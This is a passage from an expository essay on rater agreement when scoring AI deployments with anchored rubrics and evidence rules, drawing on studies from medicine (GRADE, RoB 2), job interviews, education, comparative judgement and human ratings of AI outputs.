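| With anchors and evidence rules | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 5 |

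The anchors removed four fifths of the differences in raters' severity, but the ICC rose by only 0.05. Removing all of those differences would bring it to just 0.40, because most of the noise comes from raters weighing the evidence differently and making slips.

Raters could easily miss how much they disagree, because each would have good reason to feel consistent. If one rater scored the same chatbots twice on the bare scale, the two sets of scores would correlate with each other at 0.72, but with another rater's scores at 0.40. Uhl, referring to judges, calls this an "illusion of agreement".

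The example assumes that the real differences stay at 1.0 whichever rubric is used. That is a strong assumption, and the sceptics in effect reject it in several of their objections.

### The wording needs interpretation

Universities had a similar debate after the mid-1990s, when many teachers moved from grading essays and projects as a whole to grading them criterion by criterion. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, objects that most criteria are words, such as "coherence" or "originality", whose meaning depends on context. A criterion may mean different things to two teachers, or to one teacher in two courses. Criteria that look distinct on paper also tend to overlap when teachers start marking. On this view, a rubric turns disagreement about quality into disagreement about what the rubric means.

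Sadler also describes assessors who agree on the overall grade but differ substantially on the individual criteria. Adding up item scores contributes to this, because many more combinations produce a middling total than a very high or very low one. Two experts could therefore give an AI deployment the same total while disagreeing about its incident monitoring, testing and safeguards. Anyone who publishes an agreement figure for totals should also publish one for each item.

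The objection is much stronger against adjectives than against evidence rules. Sadler accepts that markers can count or check some properties, such as length or referencing style. Scorers can likewise check whether a hospital's policy gives a number of hours for replying to an error report, but not whether its monitoring is "robust". Named examples also reduce reliance on adjectives. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Sibony and the strategy scholar Dan Lovallo describe a venture capital firm whose staff found "strong" too ambiguous a word to describe a start-up's management. The staff now compare each new founder with dozens of founders they have already met.

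Some disagreement will remain however often the rubric is redrafted. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models a rater as someone who may find several answers defensible, has to pick one and sometimes makes a mistake. Under this model, two raters who both consider 50% and 75% reasonable can still give different scores. If raters marked every level they could defend, the rubric's designers would know whether to rewrite the description or retrain the raters.

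### Experts know more than a rubric can state

Suppose the emergency physician notices that none of the fourteen entries in the hospital's error log dates from a night or a weekend. Anyone who has worked nights would suspect that nobody records the chatbot's errors outside office hours, rather than that it makes none then. A rubric is unlikely to have a line for this. Sadler calls such criteria "emergent" and considers them a normal part of expert judgement. Public rubrics for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once listed more than 50 and could have added others. Some of what experts notice may be impossible to put into words.

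Experts also combine criteria in ways that a sum can't. A missing deadline may matter little if staff read the log every day and a great deal if nobody does. Six criteria form 15 pairs that could interact like this, and adding up the scores leaves out all of these interactions. It also lets good scores elsewhere make up for a fatal flaw. Sadler proposes a demanding test for any set of criteria: nobody should be able to find outstanding work that fails to excel on all of them, or poor work that does well on all of them.

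The main reason to doubt that this extra knowledge improves scores comes from research comparing experts with formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules made the same predictions, and the rules did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 1979 another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, showed that such formulas predict well even when every cue gets the same weight. He concluded that people are good at choosing which information to look at but bad at combining it. This suggests that experts should write and score the items, and that a formula should then add up the scores.

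Sadler reads this research as more mixed, with experts consistently outperforming formulas in some settings, and doubts that it applies to grading. The formulas predicted outcomes that researchers could check later, but a grade has no such outcome. People also choose a grade's weights rather than estimating them from data. Both points apply to most scores of AI deployments. Until someone compares those scores with later incidents, Meehl's findings give us a reason to expect formulas to do well here but don't prove it.

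Raters may be able to follow a rule and still use their own judgement. In the method described in the MIT Sloan Management Review article, they score a few attributes separately, each on its own evidence, and give an overall judgement only at the end, without fixed weights. Kahneman tried a similar method with Israeli army recruits in 1956, and the separate scores combined with a late intuitive rating predicted performance best. Using the article's method, the physician would score the log by the rule and raise the missing nights afterwards.

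The order matters because, as Sadler reports, many markers often settle on an overall grade first and then adjust the scores on the criteria until the total matches. Ten items scored this way reflect one judgement, so their errors won't cancel out. Sadler does not claim that traditional overall grading works well either. Markers get tired, their standards drift, and an excellent essay can make the next one look worse.

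A free judgement at the end reintroduces rater-by-deployment differences, so a panel should publish that judgement alongside the item scores, not instead of them. The evidence from business is also limited. The venture capital firm's staff believed the method had led them to better investments, but measuring its effects would take years.

### Agreement on what is easy to document

Raters easily agree on whether a document exists, so designers who want a high agreement score will be tempted to ask about documents. At least one experiment on AI outputs found that agreement rose without a gain in accuracy. Ratings of companies' written promises, such as those by Stelling and colleagues, run the same risk.

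A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose unaided raters have a single-rater ICC of 1/3, and that what they agree on is safety. One rater's score then correlates with safety at √(1/3), or 0.58. A strict rubric about documents raises the ICC to 0.80, but raters now agree on the quality of the paperwork, which correlates with safety at only 0.5. One rater's score then correlates with safety at 0.5 × √0.80, or 0.45. The rubric more than doubles agreement but makes the scores a worse guide to safety. More raters would widen the gap, because averaging removes noise but can't make paperwork a better sign of safety. For a single rater, the strict rubric is the better guide only if paperwork correlates with safety above about 0.65.

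The calculation favours unaided raters, since some of their agreement may come from shared admiration for a well-known company. It also assumes that an evidence rule can require only documents. A rule could instead require the time the hospital took to correct each of its last ten errors, which is nearly as easy to check and much closer to what patients care about. When a regulator wants to know whether a company has made an enforceable commitment, raters should score the document. The objection is sound against badly chosen evidence, and a rubric's designers have to answer it for each item.

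### More precision than the evidence supports

Sceptics suspect that a score such as 34% is often a guess that readers trust too much because it looks like a measurement. Attempts to put numbers on safety cases give them some support. A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, for a claim such as "deploying this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how confident one could be in a small part of such a case.

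The claim they examined was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It depends on three smaller claims:

- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day;
- staff update the safety case within five days of detection;
- the developer takes the system offline within one day once the safety case no longer holds.

Each of these needs two probabilities, one for the evidence and one for the assumption that links the evidence to the claim. A seventh probability covers the assumption that the three claims together establish the main one. If all seven components must hold and are independent, the overall confidence is p⁷, where p is the confidence in each. An overall confidence of 95% then requires p = 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, setting 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, and also gives about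 99.3%.

By the first method, an expert who is 95% sure of each of the seven components should be only 70% sure of the whole. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% confidence would be extremely difficult to reach for any component, and a full safety case has many more than seven.

The requirement is less strict if the components aren't independent. The same people and budget may be behind all three claims, so the claims may succeed or fail together. If they always did, 95% for each component would be enough. Barrett and colleagues also point out that, in both methods, every extra claim that is at all uncertain lowers the total. A thorough safety case can therefore score lower than a careless one.

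People who write and review these arguments tend to distrust the numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners who work on assurance cases, which include safety cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only two had used one on a real system. One asked, if two people put in totally different numbers, "who do we trust?" Some thought "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number".

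Yet the weakness was visible only because the claims had numbers. In prose, seven well-supported claims read like a strong case, but if each is 95% likely, multiplying the probabilities gives only 70%. An anchored score is also a more modest claim than a probability, since a 2 for incident reporting may mean only that the file contains three named documents. The sceptics are right about how people report scores. Even with anchors and evidence rules, one rater's score in the worked example has a typical error of 1.1 points, so a hospital that published it to one decimal place would mislead its readers. It should print the margin of error beside the score.

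### Writing to the rubric

Companies can learn from published evidence rules what to write. The risk is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. Stelling and colleagues give reasons and suggestions for improvement with each of their 780 scores, and they cite research showing that AI companies often respond to public ratings. They calculate that a company that adopted the best commitments of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. In principle, a company could reach that score by rewriting a document. Some experts in a survey cited by Barrett and colleagues similarly feared that safety cases could become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough outside evaluation.

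Copying would also lower the agreement figures, because an ICC falls when the items become more alike. If operators copied each other's wording until the real differences between items in the worked example shrank from 1.0 to 0.4, the single-rater ICC with anchors and evidence rules would fall from 0.45 to 0.25.

Rubric designers may reasonably welcome some of this. Teachers publish their criteria partly so that students can work towards them. A specific promise in a company's policy is worth having even if the company wrote it for the points, because customers and regulators can hold the company to it more easily than to a statement that it "may consider" a pause. This defence fails if nobody checks whether the company keeps its promise. Rules that require an independent test, or log entries chosen by the raters, are harder to satisfy by writing alone, but they make each score more expensive.

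### Written argument and open review

Sceptics can point to an alternative in which the operator argues in writing that its deployment is safe, and reviewers try to find fault with the argument. All 19 practitioners in the study by Diemert and colleagues had used some form of review, and one said that the best source of confidence was "a big open discussion between several reviewers and the authors". Twelve had also used "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. One organisation began to look for defeaters after it had written safety cases for several releases of its product. It found about 25 problems it had missed, roughly half of them hard to fix.

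Reviewers, especially external ones, can find problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric. Barrett and colleagues mention a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved in the review attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

It is much less clear that two groups of reviewers would reach the same verdict. Nine of the 19 practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study named subjectivity as a barrier to assessing confidence, with or without numbers. There is no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, so one team may stop at five and another at fifty. One practitioner felt that colleagues trusted peer review too much. Only six of the 19 had used the results of a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy. Diemert and colleagues recruited people from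 their professional networks and asked about their experience, which helps show what practitioners do but not how often independent teams agree.

Practitioners also treat review and rubrics as compatible. Nine used checklists, many drawn from standards such as UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles. A hospital could combine the two by having its raters score the chatbot against evidence rules and then asking an outsider to challenge the result. The raters should write down their scores before any discussion, because a persuasive physician could lead the others into the same mistake. For the same reason, board members who follow the method in MIT Sloan Management Review consider each rating individually before they discuss it as a group.

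## Trials in medicine, hiring and education that compared structured and unaided judgement

Researchers in medicine, hiring and education were testing anchors and rules long before anyone scored AI deployments. Their raters do similar work, reading or listening to material that someone else has produced and turning it into a score. In some studies, the same people, or the same kind of people, scored with and without a structure, which lets researchers estimate how much agreement the structure adds, and sometimes how much of the gain comes from training or from using more raters.

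### Rating medical evidence by impression and by rule

Panels that write medical guidelines use a system called GRADE to rate how far they can trust the evidence about a treatment, on four levels from very low to high. As *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* explains, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Raters then lower the rating for problems such as imprecise or inconsistent results, and must give a reason each time.

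*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa et al., 2013) comes closest to a direct test of anchored against unaided scoring. After two training exercises, ten students of health research methods and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE rated the evidence for 16 medical outcomes. For each outcome, they recorded an overall impression and then rated the same evidence with GRADE.

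| Reliability for two raters (95% interval) | By impression | With GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.42) | 0.66 (0.56 to 0.75) |
| GRADE group members | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.37) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.79) |

The intervals are far apart. Experience with the system also made little difference, since the students did about as well as its designers.

These figures probably describe the reliability of two raters' average score, not the agreement between one rater and another. Mustafa and colleagues also report reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.80 for three raters, and 0.79 and 0.84 for four. These match almost exactly what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for averages, provided the published summary lists the two groups in a different order for the larger panels. On this reading, a single rater's reliability was between 0.16 and 0.18 by impression and between 0.49 and 0.56 with GRADE. The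 average of four to seven people's impressions would then be about as reliable as one person using GRADE.

A weakness of the design is that raters always gave their impressions first. They knew that a more careful rating would follow, so they may have given the impression little thought, and they had already considered the evidence once by the time they used GRADE. Some of the gain could come from that extra thought. On the other hand, all the raters had just practised with GRADE, which probably made their impressions more alike than those of untrained raters. The starting levels also produce some agreement by themselves, because raters who follow the rule begin at the same level before they have judged anything.

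After the individual ratings, Mustafa and colleagues paired the raters at random and asked each pair for a joint rating, but reliability did not improve. This is a reason for a hospital with two raters to average their scores rather than hold a long meeting, although a meeting may still reveal that one rater missed a page.

Other studies of GRADE found less agreement. In an early pilot, *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.82 across 12 questions, and raters agreed poorly on the balance of benefits and harms. In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), two reviewers graded 12 outcomes from three reviews of research, and their agreement was poor to moderate. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Kumar, Miladinovic and colleagues (2016) concluded in their paper's title that GRADE "is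 reproducible when instructions are clearly operationalized", even among panel members with little experience of it.

### A detailed tool that raters applied differently

Medicine also has a highly structured tool that produced almost no agreement between raters. Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of medical research, has a tool called RoB 2 for judging whether flaws in a trial may have biased its result. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* describes how raters answer a series of "signalling" questions in five domains, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what they did about missing data. An algorithm then suggests a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each domain and for the trial as a whole.

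In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply RoB 2 to 70 trials. Agreement on the overall rating, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24). The raters had substantial experience of reviewing research, so inexperience is not a good explanation for the low agreement.

Agreement varied by domain. Kappa was 0.45 for the randomisation process, which a trial report usually describes in a sentence or two. It was 0.04 for departures from the planned treatment when raters assessed the effect of being assigned to a treatment. To judge these departures, raters often have to work out whether the trial caused them or they would have happened anyway. The overall rating adds to the disagreement because a trial counts as low risk only if all five domains do, so two raters who agree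 on four domains can still reach different overall ratings because of the fifth.

Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) then tried to improve agreement between raters in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, which covered 16 trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. Four raters first assessed five of the trials, with a kappa of −0.15. They then wrote instructions for answering each signalling question in reviews of this treatment and disease. With the instructions, kappa was 0.11 for those five trials and 0.42 for the other eleven.

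The kappa values of −0.15 and 0.42 come from different trials, so part of the rise may have nothing to do with the instructions. On the first five trials, which allow a fairer comparison, kappa rose only to 0.11, even though the raters had already worked through those trials and had written the instructions themselves. With so few trials, none of these values is precise. The study provides some evidence that detailed instructions help, but not enough to estimate the size of their effect.

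*Customized guidance/training improved the psychometric properties*, a before-and-after study of two related tools, used more material. Seven reviewers assessed 44 studies with each tool, before and after they received guidance and training. According to the GRADE Working Group (2021), the reviewers at first had only the 53 pages of public guidance for one tool, ROBINS-I, and their agreement on the overall rating was "poor". They then received a shorter document tailored to the topic, waited several weeks and assessed the studies again. Agreement rose to "fair". The first round shows that longer guidance doesn't necessarily produce more agreement, because reviewers still have to decide for themselves how general guidance applies to each study.

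Yet some review teams report excellent agreement with the same tools. *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport* reports a kappa of 0.91 between the two reviewers who applied RoB 2. The trials may have been easier to judge, and two people working on the same review tend to develop common habits. A high kappa within one team is therefore weak evidence that another team would give the same ratings.

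### Two trained raters who agreed with each other but not with the experts

One small study, *Effect of standardized training* (da Costa, Beckett and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned raters to two levels of training. The raters were four doctoral students in physical therapy who had never assessed risk of bias. All four heard a one-hour lecture on the older Cochrane tool. Two then got only some optional reading. The other two got standardised instructions with decision rules, practised on ten articles and discussed their ratings with an experienced rater, which took about eight hours in all.

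Each student rated 56 trials of treatments for knee pain. The two students in each group then resolved their disagreements, and da Costa and colleagues compared their agreed ratings with the joint ratings of two experienced raters. The table gives weighted kappas.

| Source of bias | Between the two students: lecture only | Between the two students: full training | With the experts: lecture only | With the experts: full training |
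|---|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers generated the random sequence | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Whether they concealed the next assignment | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Blinding of patients | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Blinding of therapists | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

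The fully trained students agreed almost perfectly with each other on all six items. They also agreed with the experts more than the other pair did on every item, but the difference was statistically significant only for concealment and incomplete data.

On the blinding of outcome assessors, the trained students agreed with each other on every trial (kappa 1.00) but had a kappa of only 0.41 with the experts, who used the same written instructions. Patients in the trials reported their own pain, so the students and the experts may have disagreed about who the "assessor" was. Someone who saw only the students' agreement with each other would have concluded that the instructions left no room for interpretation.

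The sample is small despite the 56 trials, because only two people received each kind of training. If one pair happened to think alike, random assignment could not correct for it. The experts are not a neutral standard, since one of them taught the trained students. The study also tests rules and practice together, so it can't separate the effect of anchors from that of calibration sessions.

The rules probably contributed to the agreement, because the trial reports left a great deal out. The experts found 42 of the 56 reports unclear about concealment. A related study, *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, describes a rule for such cases. A trial was rated "low risk" only if its researchers had assigned patients centrally or had used envelopes that were sequentially numbered, opaque and sealed. If the report left out any of these three safeguards,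 the rating was "unclear". This is an evidence expectation in the strict sense, and it tells raters what to do when a document lacks the information they need. In that study, agreement was high within the team that used the rules but poor between that team and the Cochrane reviewers, who had rated the same trials for their own reviews.

### Structured job interviews

Studies of job interviews involve far more raters. In an unstructured interview, interviewers ask what they like and form an overall opinion, while in a highly structured one they ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers by fixed rules. *The Employment Interview* (Judge, Higgins and Cable, 2000) reports a 1995 meta-analysis by James Conway, Robert Jako and Deborah Goodman that pooled 111 reliability coefficients. When interviewers met candidates separately, average reliability was 0.37 for unstructured interviews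 and 0.59 for highly structured ones.

Structure affects the evidence as well as the scoring. Interviewers who ask different questions hear different answers, so they score different evidence. Standard questions remove that difference. Conway and colleagues found that standard questions mattered more when interviewers met candidates separately than when they sat on the same panel, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from giving everyone the same evidence.

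Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch (2013), in *Employment Interview Reliability*, updated the analysis with 125 coefficients from interviews with 32,428 people. Average reliability was 0.74 for interviewers on the same panel but 0.44 for those who held separate interviews. Panel members hear the same answers on the same day, so if a candidate is unusually nervous, they all give lower scores and still agree. Huffcutt and colleagues therefore warn against relying on estimates that leave out this source of error. They also found that highly structured interviews held separately were less reliable than they had expected, which suggests the earlier figure of 0.59 was somewhat too high.

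Comparisons of structured with unstructured interviews test several components together, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from anchored scales alone. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) lists 15 possible components of structure. The 104 interviews it examined had about six on average. Two thirds used anchored scales, and about half included interviewer training.

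Levashina and colleagues also describe a 2002 meta-analysis by Paul Taylor and Bruce Small that comes closer to isolating the effect of anchors. It covered 19 studies of interviews in which candidates described how they had behaved in past situations. Reliability was 0.77 with anchored scales and 0.73 without them. The studies differed in other ways, but the small gap suggests that anchors add little to reliability once interviewers all ask the same kind of question.

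With the Spearman-Brown formula, we can compare these gains with the effect of averaging over more raters. The last column gives the number of raters *without* the structure whose average would be as reliable as one rater with it:

| What changed | Single-rater reliability without it | With it | Equivalent number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE instead of an impression | 0.16 to 0.18 | 0.49 to 0.56 | 4 to 7 |
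| A highly structured interview instead of an unstructured one | 0.37 | 0.59 | 2.5 |
| Anchored scales added to an interview about past behaviour | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The comparison is rough and may understate how much anchors help, because studies of interviews mostly report correlations between interviewers. Like an ICC for consistency, these correlations would not show harsh and lenient raters moving closer together.

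Anchors seem to have improved validity more than agreement. In Taylor and Small's analysis, the correlation between interview scores and job performance was 0.35 with anchored scales and 0.26 without. More reliable scores predict slightly better, but a rise in reliability from 0.73 to 0.77 would lift a correlation of 0.26 only to about 0.27, so something else must explain the rest of the difference. The anchors may have directed interviewers' attention to behaviour that matters in the job, or the studies with anchors may have been better in other respects. Either way, this result counts against the suspicion that anchors always increase agreement by making the scores less meaningful.

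### Anchored scales for rating employees

The best-known anchors come from staff appraisal. In 1963, the psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published a method for writing *behaviourally anchored rating scales*, which they developed with nurses. Nurses described examples of good and bad work, and a separate group sorted the examples by the quality each one illustrated. Smith and Kendall dropped the examples that people sorted inconsistently, and judges placed the rest on a scale. The anchors were therefore descriptions that people in the job had already interpreted in the same way, which partly answers Sadler's objection to vague criteria.

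Reviews from the 1970s onwards compared these scales with plainer ones and, to the disappointment of many researchers, found little difference in reliability or validity. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* sums up the comparisons by stating that changing the scale "has not been a particularly useful strategy" for improving performance ratings.

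This result may differ from those for GRADE because the GRADE raters all had the same evidence. Two supervisors who rate an employee have seen that employee on different days and doing different tasks, and they rely on memory. An anchor can define a 4 for them, but it can't give them the same observations. So evidence rules should help most where all raters can see the same material, as they usually can when they score an AI deployment from a file.

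Training raters has a better record than changing the scale. In 1994, David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt pooled studies of rater training and found that *frame-of-reference training* improved accuracy most. Raters learn what each level of performance looks like, score practice cases and compare their scores with agreed ones, which closely resembles a calibration session. This training raised accuracy by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, though researchers usually measured accuracy against the same sort of expert scores that the trainees had learned to imitate.

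Scales and training also affect each other. Pulakos (1984), in *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy*, compared anchored scales with scales on which raters record how often they have seen a behaviour, and designed separate training for each. *The Development of Training Programs*, which covers the same scales and training, reports that raters agreed more when their training matched their scale. General advice about avoiding errors is therefore a poor substitute for practice with the actual rubric.

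Harold Rugg, who studied ratings of US Army personnel, had concluded by 1922 that averaging several people's judgements gives more accurate ratings (Saal, 1980). Employers rarely average ratings in appraisals, because an employee often has only one supervisor who knows the work well.

### Rubrics in schools and universities

Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of educational rubrics in 2007. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they have separate criteria, are written for a specific task and come with example answers or rater training. Minozzi and colleagues similarly concluded that, in medicine, instructions for one treatment and one disease worked better than the general tool. Jonsson and Svingby also concluded that a rubric does not by itself make judgements valid.

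Their review is weaker evidence on the effect of rubrics than the GRADE study, even though it covers many more studies. Many of those studies measured agreement among teachers who all had a rubric, with no comparison group without one. We can't tell whether a rubric improved agreement if we know only that teachers using it agreed 70% of the time, and not how often the same teachers would have agreed without it.

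Having separate criteria also doesn't guarantee separate judgements. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* (Greatorex, Johnson and Coleman, 2017) discusses research in which examiners scored several traits but tended to make one overall judgement of the student. Averaging scores across the criteria then removes little error, as with Sadler's markers who settle on a grade first.

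### Comparing two pieces of work at a time

The strongest rival to anchors does away with scores altogether. In *comparative judgement*, a judge sees two essays and says only which is better. Many judges do this for many pairs, and a statistical model then places all the essays on one scale. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. The version in common use assumes that

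probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where *a* and *b* are the quality of the two essays. If they are equal, each wins half the time. If A is one unit better, it wins 73% of the time. The model finds the values that best fit all the judges' choices.

Comparative judgement removes the effect of rater severity, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can both say that A is better than B. Judges don't have to agree on what a 7 means, and they can consider anything they notice, including qualities that no rubric mentions. They can still disagree about what matters, as when the physician prefers full logs and the engineer prefers firm deadlines.

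The high reliability figures for comparative judgement describe the combined result of many judgements, like the reliability of a panel's average, so they shouldn't be compared with the reliability of one rater using a rubric. San Verhavert, Renske Bouwer and colleagues pooled 49 comparative judgement assessments in 2019 and found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons for each piece of work, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. If twelve people each gave an essay an ordinary mark, their average would reach 0.70 even if a single marker's reliability were only 0.16.

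A more serious criticism concerns how researchers calculate the figure. The usual coefficient, called scale separation reliability, is

reliability = 1 − (average squared error of the estimates / variance of the estimates)

To save time, some systems choose the pairs adaptively, matching essays that have done equally well so far. This can inflate the coefficient. Suppose sixteen essays are equally good and the judges choose by tossing a coin. After the first round, the system pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. After four rounds, one essay has won every time, mostly against opponents that had also been winning. The model therefore places it far above the rest, although it won by luck. The variance of the estimates grows, and the coefficient rises with it.

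In 2015, Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, showed with simulations that adaptive pairing could produce high reliability even from random choices. Some early trials that reported reliabilities above 0.9 had used adaptive pairing, so those values are probably too high. Random pairing avoids this fault. A still better check is to split the judges into two groups, calculate a scale from each and correlate the two scales.

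For AI deployments, the time required would be a larger obstacle. Comparing thirty deployments twelve times each would take 180 comparisons, and a judge would have to consider two files for each one. This is manageable with short essays but hardly with files that take hours to read. The result would also be a ranking, so a hospital could learn that its chatbot is better than most and still not know whether it is safe enough to use.

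### What carries over to AI deployments

Trial reports and AI deployment files are both written by the people whose work is being judged, and job candidates also supply their own evidence. Judge and colleagues describe a study in which the average applicant made 33 self-promoting statements in a half-hour interview, and research they cite found that such tactics improve interviewers' ratings. Yet interviewers agreed more when the interview was structured. Self-serving evidence therefore doesn't prevent agreement, because raters can all be impressed by the same claim.

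Faking is mainly a problem for validity, and asking for more detail may not solve it. Levashina and colleagues report that in their own earlier experiment, follow-up questions made candidates *more* likely to fake their answers, apparently because candidates took the questions as a hint about what the interviewer wanted. AI companies can read a published rubric in the same way. The knee-pain researchers couldn't, because they had written up their trials before da Costa and colleagues drafted any instructions. Raters who score AI deployments can therefore expect evidence that fits the rules better than trial reports do, which strengthens the case for rules that an operator can't satisfy by writing alone.

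The small number of cases mainly makes agreement hard to measure. If two raters' scores for 56 trials correlate at 0.50, the 95% interval is roughly 0.27 to 0.67. With ten AI deployments, the same correlation would have an interval from −0.19 to 0.86, which is compatible with anything from no agreement to very good agreement. Adding raters does not fully make up for a shortage of cases.

When there are few cases, good instructions can also take more time to prepare than they save. Minozzi and colleagues spent about 40 hours on the practice round and the instructions for RoB 2. Afterwards, the time needed for each trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. At that rate, they would have needed about 19 trials to recover the 40 hours, and they had 16. An organisation that scores a handful of deployments a year is unlikely to save time, because it might have to rewrite its instructions before it had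 recovered the hours spent on them. Greater agreement may still justify the work.

Unlike a published trial report, a deployment can also change while people are scoring it. If one rater examines a chatbot in March and another in May, after the operator has replaced the underlying model, they are like interviewers who met the same candidate separately and heard different answers. The gap between 0.44 and 0.74 in Huffcutt and colleagues' analysis gives some idea of how much this could reduce agreement, though that analysis concerned people, not software. The simplest remedy is to give all raters the same dated file and the same version of the system. Their scores will then describe the deployment as it was on that date, and the raters will have to score it again when the system changes.

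## Experiments that changed the rubric and measured agreement on AI outputs

AI outputs should suit this kind of experiment better than job interviews do, because every rater can read the same text. But few researchers have changed only the rubric, and most who did used AI raters. An AI rater, or AI judge, is a language model that scores an output against a rubric. A rubric change that helps AI raters may not help people, so the two need separate evidence.

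### Human raters: specific items and broad ratings

In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that talks to patients by video. Ten resident physicians played the patients in 20 scripted cases. After each call they scored the "doctor", who was either a primary care physician or one of three AI systems.

Raters filled in two forms. One was specific to the case, with items scored 0, 1 or 2 and a description of what each score meant. In a back pain case, for instance, the doctor had to ask about fevers, chills and intravenous drug use. The other form had the same 14 broad questions for every case, such as how empathic the doctor was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

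Two residents played each of ten cases, so Shah and colleagues could check whether the two ranked the doctors alike. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau ranged from 0.545 to 0.878 for the seven parts of the case-specific form and was 0.915 for its total. It ranged from −0.063 to 0.862 for the broad questions. Shah and colleagues conclude that the narrower, anchored items were more reproducible.

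That is true on the whole, but seven of the 14 broad questions produced at least as much agreement as the weakest part of the case-specific form. Among the broad questions, agreement was highest on things a rater can more or less tick off, such as whether the doctor took a family history (0.862). It was lowest on how clearly the doctor explained things (0.144) and whether the doctor addressed the patient's concerns (−0.063). The subject of a question may therefore have mattered as much as its anchors, especially since the broad questions also came with written definitions.

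This was not a controlled test of anchors, because the two forms also differed in content and scale. Each part of the case-specific form added up several items, which cancels out some error. Each resident scored their own call rather than a shared recording, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the calls.

### Human raters: good and bad rubrics

In a small experiment in *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the raters and the material the same. RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of AI answers, chosen to be hard to judge. The worse answer is often longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. For each pair, annotators wrote a short list of yes/no criteria based only on the user's request, without seeing the answers.

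Two experienced annotators then picked the better answer in 100 of the pairs, using two kinds of criteria. They were right 92% of the time with the human-written criteria and 61% of the time with criteria generated by Google's Gemini model. Guessing would give 50%. The gap is large, but only two people took part. They also never judged the pairs without a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether the generated criteria were better or worse than none.

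It also measured accuracy rather than agreement. If two people average 92% accuracy when choosing between pairs of answers, they must agree on at least 84% of the pairs. If they average 61%, they could agree on anywhere from 22% to 100%, and a bad rubric could produce full agreement by leading both to the same wrong answers.

One user in the collection asked for Java code to convert database queries "to handle all the cases", which is impossible. The human-written criteria required the response to state this, while the generated criteria required particular software libraries. Two raters who faithfully applied the generated criteria would agree perfectly in rejecting a response that honestly said the task was impossible.

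### Human raters: scoring and comparing

The largest planned comparison with human experts compared scoring with a rubric to choosing between answers without one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. They had an AI model write each answer at three levels of quality by asking for more or less depth, precision, nuance and so on. Each lawyer scored all three answers on some tasks, using a rubric that legal experts had written for the task, and picked the better answer in each pair on the others.

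The lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time, but gave it the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. Scoring an answer took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for making a choice.

Yang and colleagues also pooled the judgements on each task and compared the resulting order with the intended one. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. These figures look much further apart than the 66.9% and 54.2% because each pools about 17 judgements per pair of levels, so the percentages are a better guide for a hospital with one or two raters.

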